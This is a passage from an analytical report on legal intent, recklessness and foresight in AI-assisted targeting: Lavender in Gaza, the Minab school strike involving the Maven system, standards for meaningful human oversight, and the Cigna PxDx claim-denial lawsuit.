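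Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or a system built on the same technology. But the lecture does not show how officers used the tool after October 2023, and Human Rights Watch could not establish how far they combined it with other intelligence. The directives don't show how officers used the tool in practice either, since officers may have ignored them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests AI was used more for speed than accuracy, but that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

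One of Abraham's sources, an officer, said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But another officer said that the army began tracking everyone on Lavender's list a few weeks into the war. The number of deaths traceable to a Lavender score could differ greatly between the two accounts.

Later evidence shows the scale of the killing more clearly than Lavender's part in it. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites UN satellite analysis that found about 193,000 damaged or destroyed buildings by July 2025, some 78% of all structures in Gaza. The UN's humanitarian office has published the Gaza Health Ministry's count of more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Israeli military officials had disputed the ministry's figures during the fighting, but reportedly accepted a total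 of about 70,000 in January 2026.

The proportion of civilians among the dead is still disputed. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* bases its estimate on the army's own list of militants. Israel Hayom (2025), an Israeli newspaper, objected that this method counts as civilians members of smaller armed groups, wartime recruits and fighters whom the army could not identify. An IDF spokesperson called the figures wrong. Even an undisputed percentage would not show how many people died because of a wrong Lavender entry, since it would include bystanders and people killed in every other kind of attack.

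The documentary *Naza*, which won a prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026, contains further testimony from soldiers about the army's methods. Abraham co-directed it, so it is not fully independent of his earlier report. Woodcock and Rehak argue in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war, but their description of Lavender's data draws partly on Abraham's reporting.

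### Does a known error rate amount to knowing harm?

If Abraham's sources are right, there is a simple argument that the people who approved the use of Lavender's lists knowingly harmed civilians:

1. They knew that about one entry in ten was wrong.
2. The army attacked many people on the lists, and no later check would have caught most of the errors.
3. It was therefore virtually certain that some of the attacks would target civilians.
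4. A person who acts in the awareness that a harm is virtually certain causes it knowingly.
5. The people who approved the policy therefore harmed civilians knowingly.

Premise 1 depends on who saw the result of the sample check. B. knew the figure, and whoever authorised the policy because of that check presumably knew it too. The premise also gives armies a reason not to test their systems, because a law that punished only knowledge would favour an army that never learned its system's error rate. Wilful blindness covers commanders who avoid testing because they suspect the result, while those who never think of testing are negligent.

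The obvious objection to premise 2 is that the figure of 3,700 counts wrong listings, not deaths. After Lavender flagged a man, officers had to confirm his sex, track him to a house, estimate how many civilians were inside and assign a bomb. Sometimes he wasn't there when the bomb fell. An officer told Abraham that when one attack fell through, 36,000 other targets were waiting, which suggests that the army never struck most of the people on the list.

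The objection lowers the estimated number of victims, but there were probably still some. If the army struck one listed person in ten, and wrong entries were as likely to lead to a strike as correct ones, it attacked about 370 people by mistake. After a hundred strikes, the chance that every target was correct would be 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. B. said that the army "took out thousands of people". So if the reporting is accurate, premise 3 follows almost regardless of the exact error rate.

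Premise 4 is more controversial, because all weapons have some error rate. A general who orders a month of artillery fire knows that some shells will go astray and may kill civilians. A government that builds a long tunnel can predict from experience that some workers will die. Few people would call either of them a knowing killer. If the argument about Lavender implies that they are, it seems flawed.

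One reply is that all three knowingly cause deaths, but a person can knowingly cause harm without doing wrong, and the general and the government may have a good justification. The tunnel workers also accepted the job and have safety rules to protect them. The artillery comparison is closer, but a stray shell misses a lawful target, whereas a bomb guided by a wrong Lavender entry hits its intended target, who is a civilian. Under the law of war, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt and must take all feasible precautions. Neither rule specifies an acceptable error rate, but both make it hard to treat a 10% chance that the target is a civilian as routine.

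Another reply distinguishes between the policy and the single strike. The officer who approves one name thinks it is probably right but takes a 10% risk of attacking a civilian, which is a case for recklessness or *dolus eventualis*, not knowledge. One of Abraham's sources, defending the policy, described accepting the system's margin of error for junior militants, "risking attacking by mistake, and to live with it", which is close to a textbook statement of *dolus eventualis*. An officer who approves forty names a day has about a 1.5% chance of approving no wrong names that day, so after a week he knows that he has approved attacks on civilians, though he can't say which attacks those were. The commander who authorises the whole system knows from the beginning that it will lead to attacks on civilians.

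The law of war generally examines attacks one at a time, and Ben Daniel argues that this reveals almost nothing about the overall result when a system produces thousands of targets. He goes further, contending that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and that AI gave them the means. He bases that claim on their public statements and reported cabinet remarks rather than on Lavender's error rate, which supports only the weaker conclusion that the people who approved the policy foresaw the mistakes. A CX50 panel that counts oblique intention as intent would still have to decide whether that intent extends to victims nobody could identify beforehand.

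Defenders of Lavender can also argue that human analysts may err more. B. said that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument about whether the risk was justified, but it doesn't address whether anyone knew about the risk. It also requires a measured error rate for human analysts, which Abraham's sources did not provide. Even a system with a lower error rate can make more errors if it produces more names. Suppose analysts working by hand get 20% of their targets wrong but can produce only 1,000 names. They make 200 mistakes, while a system with half their error rate makes 3,700 if it lists 37,000 people. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

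Whether the risk was justified also depends on how much work it would have taken to reduce it. Checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or a working week for five people. If each check took an hour, a hundred analysts working ten hours a day would need just over five weeks. An hour might not be enough to settle a difficult case, and the checks would have slowed the army's attacks. But it is hard to see why attacks on low-ranking men asleep at home could not have waited.

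Focusing on wrong entries can also obscure a larger group of victims, the people who lived with the men Lavender identified correctly. The army expected to kill them. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The army sometimes authorised more than 100 when the target was a senior commander, and B. said officers knew that one such strike would kill that many. Officers foresaw these deaths strike by strike, so showing foresight requires no statistical argument. The legal question is whether the deaths were excessive in relation to the military advantage. The IDF says that it carries out no strikes that are excessive in this sense, and that commanders must judge proportionality by what they know beforehand, not by the results.

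### What programmers can foresee

The people who build a system often learn about its errors first. Bo argues that programmers of autonomous weapons can bear criminal responsibility for risks that are inherent in their system, that they could understand and foresee, and that their job required them to prevent. Because many people work on a weapon, the last condition keeps any one programmer from being responsible for all of it.

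On this account, a programmer could be responsible for a badly designed algorithm that can't tell civilians from fighters. She would usually not be responsible for mistakes in data somebody else labelled, or for an enemy changing tactics in ways nobody could predict. If an enemy disguises a target or feeds the system false data, her responsibility depends on whether she could have foreseen that kind of attack and protected the system against it.

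Programmers rarely intend to kill civilians, so most cases against them would depend on recklessness or *dolus eventualis*. Bo warns that if international courts exclude these states of mind, programmers will escape responsibility in most situations where war crimes are likely. Bo accepts that it matters if a programmer knows about risks only in the abstract and has no say in any particular attack, but notes that programmers of autonomous weapons may have to update the software or adjust the targeting criteria during an operation. They may then know a good deal about the attack that follows.

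Humans approved Lavender's targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but a similar analysis applies. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data science team that trained it, was troubled that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He understood that this would make the system more likely to flag civilians. If the programmers chose the definition themselves, the resulting errors were inherent in their design, and they could foresee them. If commanders imposed it, they bear most of the responsibility for that choice, though a programmer who understood the consequences and said nothing might still have failed in her duty.

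What programmers could foresee also depends on how they expected the army to use their work. Until about two weeks into the war, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool, and the head of AI at Unit 8200 had said in his lecture that people "of flesh and blood" would make the decisions. A programmer who believed this could expect some scores to be wrong, but could also expect analysts to catch many of the errors before a strike. The same scores became far more dangerous once the army stopped requiring checks. Any programmer who learned of the change and kept supplying scores could foresee strikes on civilians, even if she had not changed the code.

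## The Minab school strike as a test of intent and foresight

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. As with Lavender, a faulty intelligence record and an AI system both reportedly contributed. But the error in Minab concerned one building instead of thousands of names, so investigators can ask what each person who handled the record knew. A UN mission found that the United States acted recklessly and committed a war crime, while some lawyers think the known facts show only negligence. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry.

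### What is established

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once belonged to the base. NPR (2026) found from satellite images that a wall was built to separate them between 2013 and 2016. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, narrows this to between February and September 2016. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, reports that by the time of the war the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and pink and blue walls. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* adds that anyone could have found the school online.

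YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN mission put the strike between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, and weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States is the only country known to have used Tomahawks in this war.

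President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, and later suggested that Iran might have Tomahawk missiles of its own. On 19 May the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted responsibility as of mid-September.

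The death toll depends on who is counting:

- The UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Fifteen were six years old.
- Minab's prosecutor gave a figure of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers.
- Iranian state media reported 168.
- Just Security gives at least 165 and Kumar at least 175. Both wrote before the UN mission published its count.

Accounts also differ on how many missiles hit the school. The UN mission found two hits a short time apart. After the first hit, on the lower floor, children went upstairs, and the second missile hit them there. Just Security describes three strikes, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the pupils. The difference could matter a great deal for intent, because firing a second missile after seeing the result of the first would be very incriminating.

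### From an old record to an approved target

What happened inside the US military is much less certain, because almost all the information comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the school building as part of the naval base, which it had been about ten years earlier. The New York Times reported that CENTCOM officers used the DIA's records to create the strike coordinates without checking the records against recent images. Just Security and Kumar both rely on that report.

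Sources gave The Washington Post (2026) a less clear account. One said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the missiles hit the school by mistake or because officials thought it was the depot. Another said, "Initially there was some confusion on why it was on the target list." If somebody mistook the school for a depot, an analyst made a new error in 2026, whereas if the DIA record was simply out of date, the officers inherited an old one. The second explanation has more support, but who an inquiry should focus on depends on which is correct.

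The record then reportedly passed through the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets, which officers approve or reject. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Reportedly, Maven recommended the school as a target based on the outdated record, and a human approved it.

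Press reports, including Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, give several reasons why nobody caught the error. Staff trusted Maven too much. The time needed to prepare a target list had fallen from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose job would have been to ask what a building was now used for, were not involved. Newsweek also mentions ignored warnings.

Evidence from outside the inquiry supports the claim about specialists. Kumar cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled 90% of its civilian-harm teams. The claim about over-trust is harder to assess. In the spring, officials told reporters that an AI error was unlikely to have caused the strike, but by the autumn the press was citing officials who blamed over-reliance on AI. These statements are compatible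 if Maven made no error of its own and only passed on the DIA's. Just Security had already suggested that software like Maven may have given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence".

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That may be true in the sense that Maven worked as designed. It doesn't address whether the designers should have built Maven to flag a ten-year-old record, or whether the Pentagon asked them to.

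Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, so his assurance describes how the process is supposed to work, not what happened at Minab. If a human did approve the target, investigators could infer from that whose state of mind to examine, but very little about what that person knew or intended.

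### The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry

The US military began a preliminary inquiry within days, and it found that American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon then opened an investigation under Army Regulation 15-6, in which a commander appoints an officer to establish facts and make recommendations. A general from outside the chain of command is leading it. An unnamed official told NPR that the investigation would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened".

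That wording presupposes that the strike was unintentional. Investigators who set out to explain a mistake may never ask whether anyone knew the building was a school. President Trump drew the same conclusion in June, which the public cannot check. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that he cited an investigation and said that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school.

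In July, lawmakers called on the Pentagon to publish its findings on the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had put off a related review of the intelligence. It added that investigators had already interviewed service members who took part in the strike. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) carried further claims from officials involved in the inquiry, who said that Washington had known within hours that its forces were responsible. Press TV is Iranian state television and has an obvious interest in the story. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still released nothing as of 26 November.

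Earlier cases give little reason to expect a finding about criminal intent. After American aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military accepted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It declined to call the strikes war crimes, saying that label "is typically reserved for intentional acts". Kumar notes that only minor discipline followed.

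### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

The UN's Human Rights Council created the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. In a report published on 17 September 2026, the mission, chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity and the United States of war crimes. It interviewed 73 people for the whole report and studied satellite images, videos and munition fragments. It wrote to the US government three times and received no answer.

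The mission found that the missiles hit the centre of the school in Minab and concluded that the building "was the intended point of impact". It ruled out the possibilities that the missiles had gone astray or that the damage was a side effect of the attack on the base. It also found that the building was clearly identifiable as a school, with no sign of military use. The mission accepted that outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation for the strike, but decided that the failure to update that intelligence went "beyond mere negligence". It wrote that American forces had fired while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", and therefore concluded that the US had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness".

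The mission found intent to hit the building and recklessness about whether it was a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) opens by saying that the US "intentionally targeted" the school building, which is accurate in the sense that somebody chose those coordinates and the missiles went where they were sent. But an officer can aim at a building without knowing what it is, and someone applying the CX50 wording to this report would have to keep the two findings separate. On the mission's account, nobody intended the children's deaths, even though the mission used the word "wilfully" and found a war crime.

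Reuters initially reported that the US had acted on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) carries Reuters' correction, which removes the commander and instead cites the school's closeness to the naval complex. The correction matters for judging intent because a planner who bombs a building to kill someone inside has thought about who is there, but one working from an old label may not have.

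The weakest step in the mission's argument is the claim that the Americans were aware of a substantial risk. Satellite images and munition fragments can't show what an American officer knew, so the mission had to infer it.

The inference has some force. US targeting doctrine requires officers to check that information is current, so the military must know that records go out of date. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an old map. So the military certainly knew about this type of error, but it is less clear that anyone involved in the Minab strike considered the risk that this particular building had changed use. The mission attributed recklessness to "the US", which avoids this difficulty, but a criminal court would need to find that a particular person was reckless.

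The mission's choice of crime is also open to question. It found that the US had launched an *indiscriminate* attack. The strike used a precision missile that hit its intended target, but in law the term includes any attack not directed at a specific military objective, and the school was not one. A defence lawyer could reply that the officers did direct the attack at a specific objective but were wrong about what it was. The proper charge would then be attacking a civilian object, for which the Rome Statute requires intention.

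According to the mission, the US committed the same crime that day in the city of Lamerd, where missiles that scatter tungsten pellets killed 22 civilians at and around a sports hall. CENTCOM denies carrying out that strike.

### The comparison with Evin prison

The mission had reached a different conclusion about intent six months earlier. In June 2025 an Israeli air strike hit Evin prison in Tehran, which holds political prisoners. To Vima gives a toll of more than 70, while Al-Quds' *UN Report Accuses Israel of War Crime Following Attack on Evin Prison* (2026) reports that the mission confirmed 80 deaths. *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime* (Farge, 2026) reports that Hossain told the Human Rights Council in March 2026 that the strike was a war crime. She said Israel had deliberately directed it at a civilian object.

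The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran usually applies a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" (*Report of the independent international fact-finding mission*, 2026), which is well below what a criminal conviction requires. It applied the same standard to Minab, so the standard of proof doesn't explain the difference between "deliberately" and "recklessly". Better access doesn't seem to explain it either, since Israel had also left a request for information unanswered.

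The most likely reason is that the two attackers had different excuses available. Evin is one of the best-known prisons in the Middle East, so it is hard to believe that Israeli planners mistook it for something else, though they might dispute that it was a purely civilian object. In Minab, an outdated record plausibly explains how officers could have aimed at a school without knowing it.

The comparison reflects well on the mission, which did not assume that a precise hit on a civilian building proves an intention to attack civilians. It did not make that finding against the US when another explanation was available. But both cases produced headlines about war crimes, and someone who read only the headlines would not know that the mission had found two different states of mind.

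### Whether recklessness is enough

Human rights groups had been more tentative in March. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the attack unlawful on 7 March and asked for a war crimes investigation. Amnesty International (2026) said that if the attackers had failed to take the necessary precautions, this "would amount to recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack". It also told Iran to move civilians away from military sites. The introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) similarly raises the question of why Iran would put a school beside a base. Iran may well have failed in its duties to the pupils, but this would not release the attacker from the duty to check.

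Most of the legal analysts agree that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Relying on a ten-year-old record for a building that anyone could look up is very hard to reconcile with that duty. On 2 April more than 100 US-based experts in international law stated that the strike probably broke the law of war, and that it could also be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

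However, failing to take precautions is not automatically a war crime, and lawyers disagree about which state of mind would make it one. Kumar argues that recklessness is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines war crimes as serious violations committed "willfully", meaning intentionally or recklessly. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view in the Galić case and others. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of someone who shells a town without intending to kill civilians, but takes a high and unjustifiable risk that they will die.

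Just Security reaches the opposite conclusion by applying Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which requires intent and knowledge. No one in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school, so a prosecution for attacking civilian objects would probably fail. Charging commanders for their subordinates' crimes would also be difficult, unless someone had specifically warned them that the building was mislabeled.

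The two analyses contradict each other less than they seem to. They use different bodies of law, and the Just Security analysis assumes that the preliminary inquiry was right to call the strike a mistake. Kumar's argument depends on evidence of recklessness that had not yet emerged in April. If an officer had read a warning about the school and gone ahead with the strike, Kumar would have a strong case and Just Security would have to reconsider at least part of its own.

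American law would matter most in practice, because the US has not joined the Rome Statute. US military lawyers generally take "willfully" to mean deliberately, which excludes recklessness. American military law also has no separate list of war crimes, so prosecutors would have to charge ordinary offences. Corn thinks a grossly negligent attack can be manslaughter, but the retired military lawyer Brian Cox doubts that homicide charges fit targeting errors. Just Security recommends a charge of dereliction of duty instead. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty to verify the target, knew or should have known about that duty, and neglected it. Negligence is enough, so the prosecutor would not have to prove what the accused believed about the school.

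That charge would treat the failure that led to more than 150 deaths as merely a breach of workplace duty. It also applies only to members of the military, so a civilian official who had removed the safeguards could not face it.

### Testing the accounts against the evidence

A few observers believe the US meant to hit a school. Al Jazeera (2026) concluded in March that the targeting was probably deliberate. It found that the school belonged to a network affiliated with the IRGC Navy, which might suggest a motive. But that link could also help explain why an intelligence record connected the site with the navy for so long.

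To apply this report's earlier test for direct intention, suppose someone had told the planners, an hour before launch, that the navy had left the building and that it was now full of children. Planners who wanted to disable the base would have had no reason to hit it, while those who wanted to kill the children would have gone ahead. Without that warning, both groups would have aimed at the middle of the roof, so the strike's precision is poor evidence of an intention to kill pupils.

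The damage to the rest of the compound suggests that the school was hit by mistake. Missiles hit most of the buildings in the same way, including a medical clinic, which the law also protects. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* describes the school as the thirteenth selected target. One would expect this pattern if officers had worked through an old plan of the base, building by building. If they hit the clinic by mistake, it is unlikely that they chose the school on purpose.

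If the strike was a mistake, the remaining question is whether the people involved were reckless or negligent, and the answer may differ from person to person. An officer who had minutes to review a list, and who believed that Maven had already checked it, may never have imagined that one of the buildings was a school. Such *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, points to negligence, or to no fault at all if nobody had trained the officer to look further. Recklessness requires consciously taking a risk, which is harder to show the more the staff trusted Maven.

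The same evidence makes the position of their superiors worse. Somebody decided that target lists could be ready in minutes and without civilian-harm specialists. In July 2025, seven months before the strike, retired military leaders publicly objected to cuts in civilian-harm work. Officials who read the objections and went ahead knew about a general danger to civilians, much like the dam director with his memo. They did not know about Minab, and would say that they had accepted a small risk for speed. But the base had been at the same site for years, and checking its buildings before the war would have taken very little time.

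A version of the error-rate argument applies to a campaign of this scale. If 99.5% of target records were up to date, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five outdated records on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 1%. A commander who knew that rate would know that the day's strikes would almost certainly hit some wrong buildings, but not that any of those buildings would be full of people. Nobody has published a real figure for the DIA's records, and possibly nobody has ever measured one.

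### The facts that would decide

The main unknowns are what information particular people had. The table shows how the answers would affect whether their conduct counts as reckless or negligent.

| Missing fact | Would support recklessness | Would support negligence |
|---|---|---|
| What the approving officer saw | Recent images, or a note that the site's use was uncertain | A military label and a set of coordinates |
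| The age of the record | Maven displayed it and the officer ignored it | Maven did not display it |
| The "no-strike" list of protected sites | Staff knew there was no current list for Minab and went ahead | Staff wrongly believed that somebody had checked the list |
| The reported warnings | They concerned old records and reached someone who could act | They went astray, or concerned something else |
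| The removal of specialists | Officials knew that no one else would do their work | Officials believed that other staff had taken it over |

A message showing that someone in the chain knew the building was a working school could support a more serious finding than recklessness. Anyone who knew this and approved the strike would also have known that it was virtually certain to kill children on a school morning, and would have obliquely intended their deaths even if the goal was to destroy the base.

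The second missile may not be further evidence of intent. A Tomahawk can take an hour or more to reach a distant target, so two missiles that arrive minutes apart may both have been in the air before the first one hit. But newer Tomahawks can receive new instructions in flight. If an operator saw pictures of children after the first explosion, had time to divert the second missile and chose not to, misidentifying the building could no longer explain the second hit.

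The Pentagon could probably settle most of this. It has interviewed the people involved, and it should have the target file, the launch times and whatever records Maven keeps of its recommendations and the time each officer spent on them.

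## Nominal control: what a human sign-off shows

According to press reports, humans approved the targets in both Gaza and Minab. An approval establishes nominal control but doesn't show that the approver decided anything. If the approval was a formality, investigators need to find out who made it so.

### When an approval is a real decision

An approval is a real decision only if the approver had effective control and also a usable alternative. In practice that means five conditions:

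- *Information:* The approver can see the evidence behind a recommendation.
- *Time:* The approver has long enough to examine that evidence.
- *Competence:* The approver can recognise a wrong recommendation. Someone who understands floods may still not know how a particular sensor fails in heavy rain.
- *Authority to refuse:* The approver can say no without needing permission or risking punishment. A written right to refuse is worth little if managers question every refusal and never question an approval.
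- *A usable alternative:* Refusing leads to something better than the recommendation. If the duty engineer in the invented flood believed that the dam would burst unless she opened every gate, she had no real choice. An option to open one gate and wait for a second reading would have given her one.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes conditions that overlap with the list above. Overseers need "epistemic access" (knowing enough to make an informed decision), the causal power to change what the system does, self-control, and fitting intentions. The last two cover failures that the list above would miss. A tired or bored reviewer can have all the necessary information and fail to take it in, and a reviewer who only wants to clear the queue may not look at it.

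Investigators can get some evidence from records of whether a reviewer catches errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer has approved all of its last 1,000 recommendations. About 100 of them were probably wrong, and the reviewer caught none. An organisation can also plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many its reviewers notice, and managers who have never done this don't know whether their reviewers catch anything.

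### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons, but for years they left the phrase largely undefined. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical definition based on "guidance control", an idea from debates about free will. Roughly, people have guidance control over an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. The paper extended this idea to machines and set out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

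Under the *tracking* condition, a system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The floodgate system did neither, since it acted on a false reading and took no account of the people living downstream, whose safety was the best reason to wait.

Under the *tracing* condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. The dam's director meets this description because he had the safety officer's memo, but the engineer barely does.

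Neither condition requires human sign-off, so a driverless car could in principle satisfy both. A weapon that fires only after a person clicks to approve could still fail both. The account is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure whether a machine responds to moral reasons, and the designer's reasons may conflict with the commander's. Tracing is more useful to an investigator, who can follow the chain of people involved until they find someone who understood the danger.

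### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but these duties do not apply yet. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reproduces much of Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse, and be proportionate to the risks and the system's autonomy.

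The article's fourth paragraph requires the provider to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 26 requires whoever deploys a high-risk system to give the overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

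This is more demanding than Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, an older rule that restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and seems to depend only on whether a human took part. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who supervises an autonomous system and can really intervene may protect people better than one who approves each decision with little scrutiny. On this view, moving a human from "in the loop" to "on the loop" can improve control.

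Article 14 covers information, competence and the power to refuse fairly well, but it sets no minimum time for each decision and no limit on how many decisions one overseer may handle. A regulator would therefore have to argue that an overworked reviewer cannot oversee "effectively". The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have applied to the strikes in Gaza or Minab even if they had fallen under European law.

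### The arithmetic of review time

Time is the easiest of the five conditions to check, because an investigator needs only three numbers:

average time per item = (number of reviewers × hours each one works) ÷ number of items

American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten people splitting the list would have had about 14 minutes per target, or just under five minutes if each worked a single eight-hour shift. Spending an hour on each target would have taken 125 people working such shifts.

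How the reviewers divide the work matters as much as how many there are. If ten officials must each approve every target, the ten signatures on each file look thorough, but each official still has only 86 seconds per target.

These sums don't prove that anyone rushed. Staff may have examined many of the targets in the weeks before the war, and reviewers may sensibly have spent more time on some targets than on others. A lone reviewer could spend 30 seconds on each of 900 easy targets and ten minutes on each of 100 difficult ones in roughly the same 24 hours. But this works only if the reviewer can tell which targets are difficult. The Minab school would have looked easy because the records reportedly listed it as part of a naval base.

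An Israeli officer reported an even shorter review time of 20 seconds for each of Lavender's junior targets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite later reporting by The Washington Post and think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the targeting errors to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, responsibility shifts further from the reviewers towards those commanders.

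### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

An American dispute over medical bills shows how a court might treat an approval that takes almost no time. The health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses and flags mismatches. A company doctor then signs the denial. The legal question is whether a doctor who signs off a computer's result has made the decision. The same question would arise with AI, although PxDx is much simpler than a modern AI system and Cigna (2025) denies in court papers that it is even an "algorithm".

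In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the same period. This average may be misleading, because the doctors reportedly signed in batches. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and put the time at ten seconds for fifty claims.

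By comparison, the lone reviewer with 1,000 targets has 72 times as long for each one. But the tasks are very different. A doctor may need only moments to confirm that a claim lacks the right diagnosis code, and a patient can appeal against a mistake, while people targeted by a missile cannot. Appeals protect patients less than they seem to, though, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to make one.

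The case of one patient who did appeal shows what the doctors could miss. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". He could not tell from the signature on that refusal whether a doctor had considered his case. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though one could hardly have been documented without a test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified.

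Cigna's lawyers dispute this account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), calling the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They say that PxDx speeds up the approval of valid claims, and that medical directors review the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before approving a denial. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

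Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors were the ones using PxDx. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, holding that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to make the decision while a medical director merely "pushes the button". He dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He allowed some of the patients to continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition.

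The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the doctors had merely pushed a button, and no trial has tested the claim. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposes 29 October as the date for the patients to request class-action status, and cites a schedule that puts the trial on 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

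Drozd's reasoning depends on the promises in the plans, so it would not bind an inquiry into a military strike. But an inquiry could borrow his method by asking what the rule requiring human approval was for and whether a click could serve that purpose.

### Experiments on automation bias

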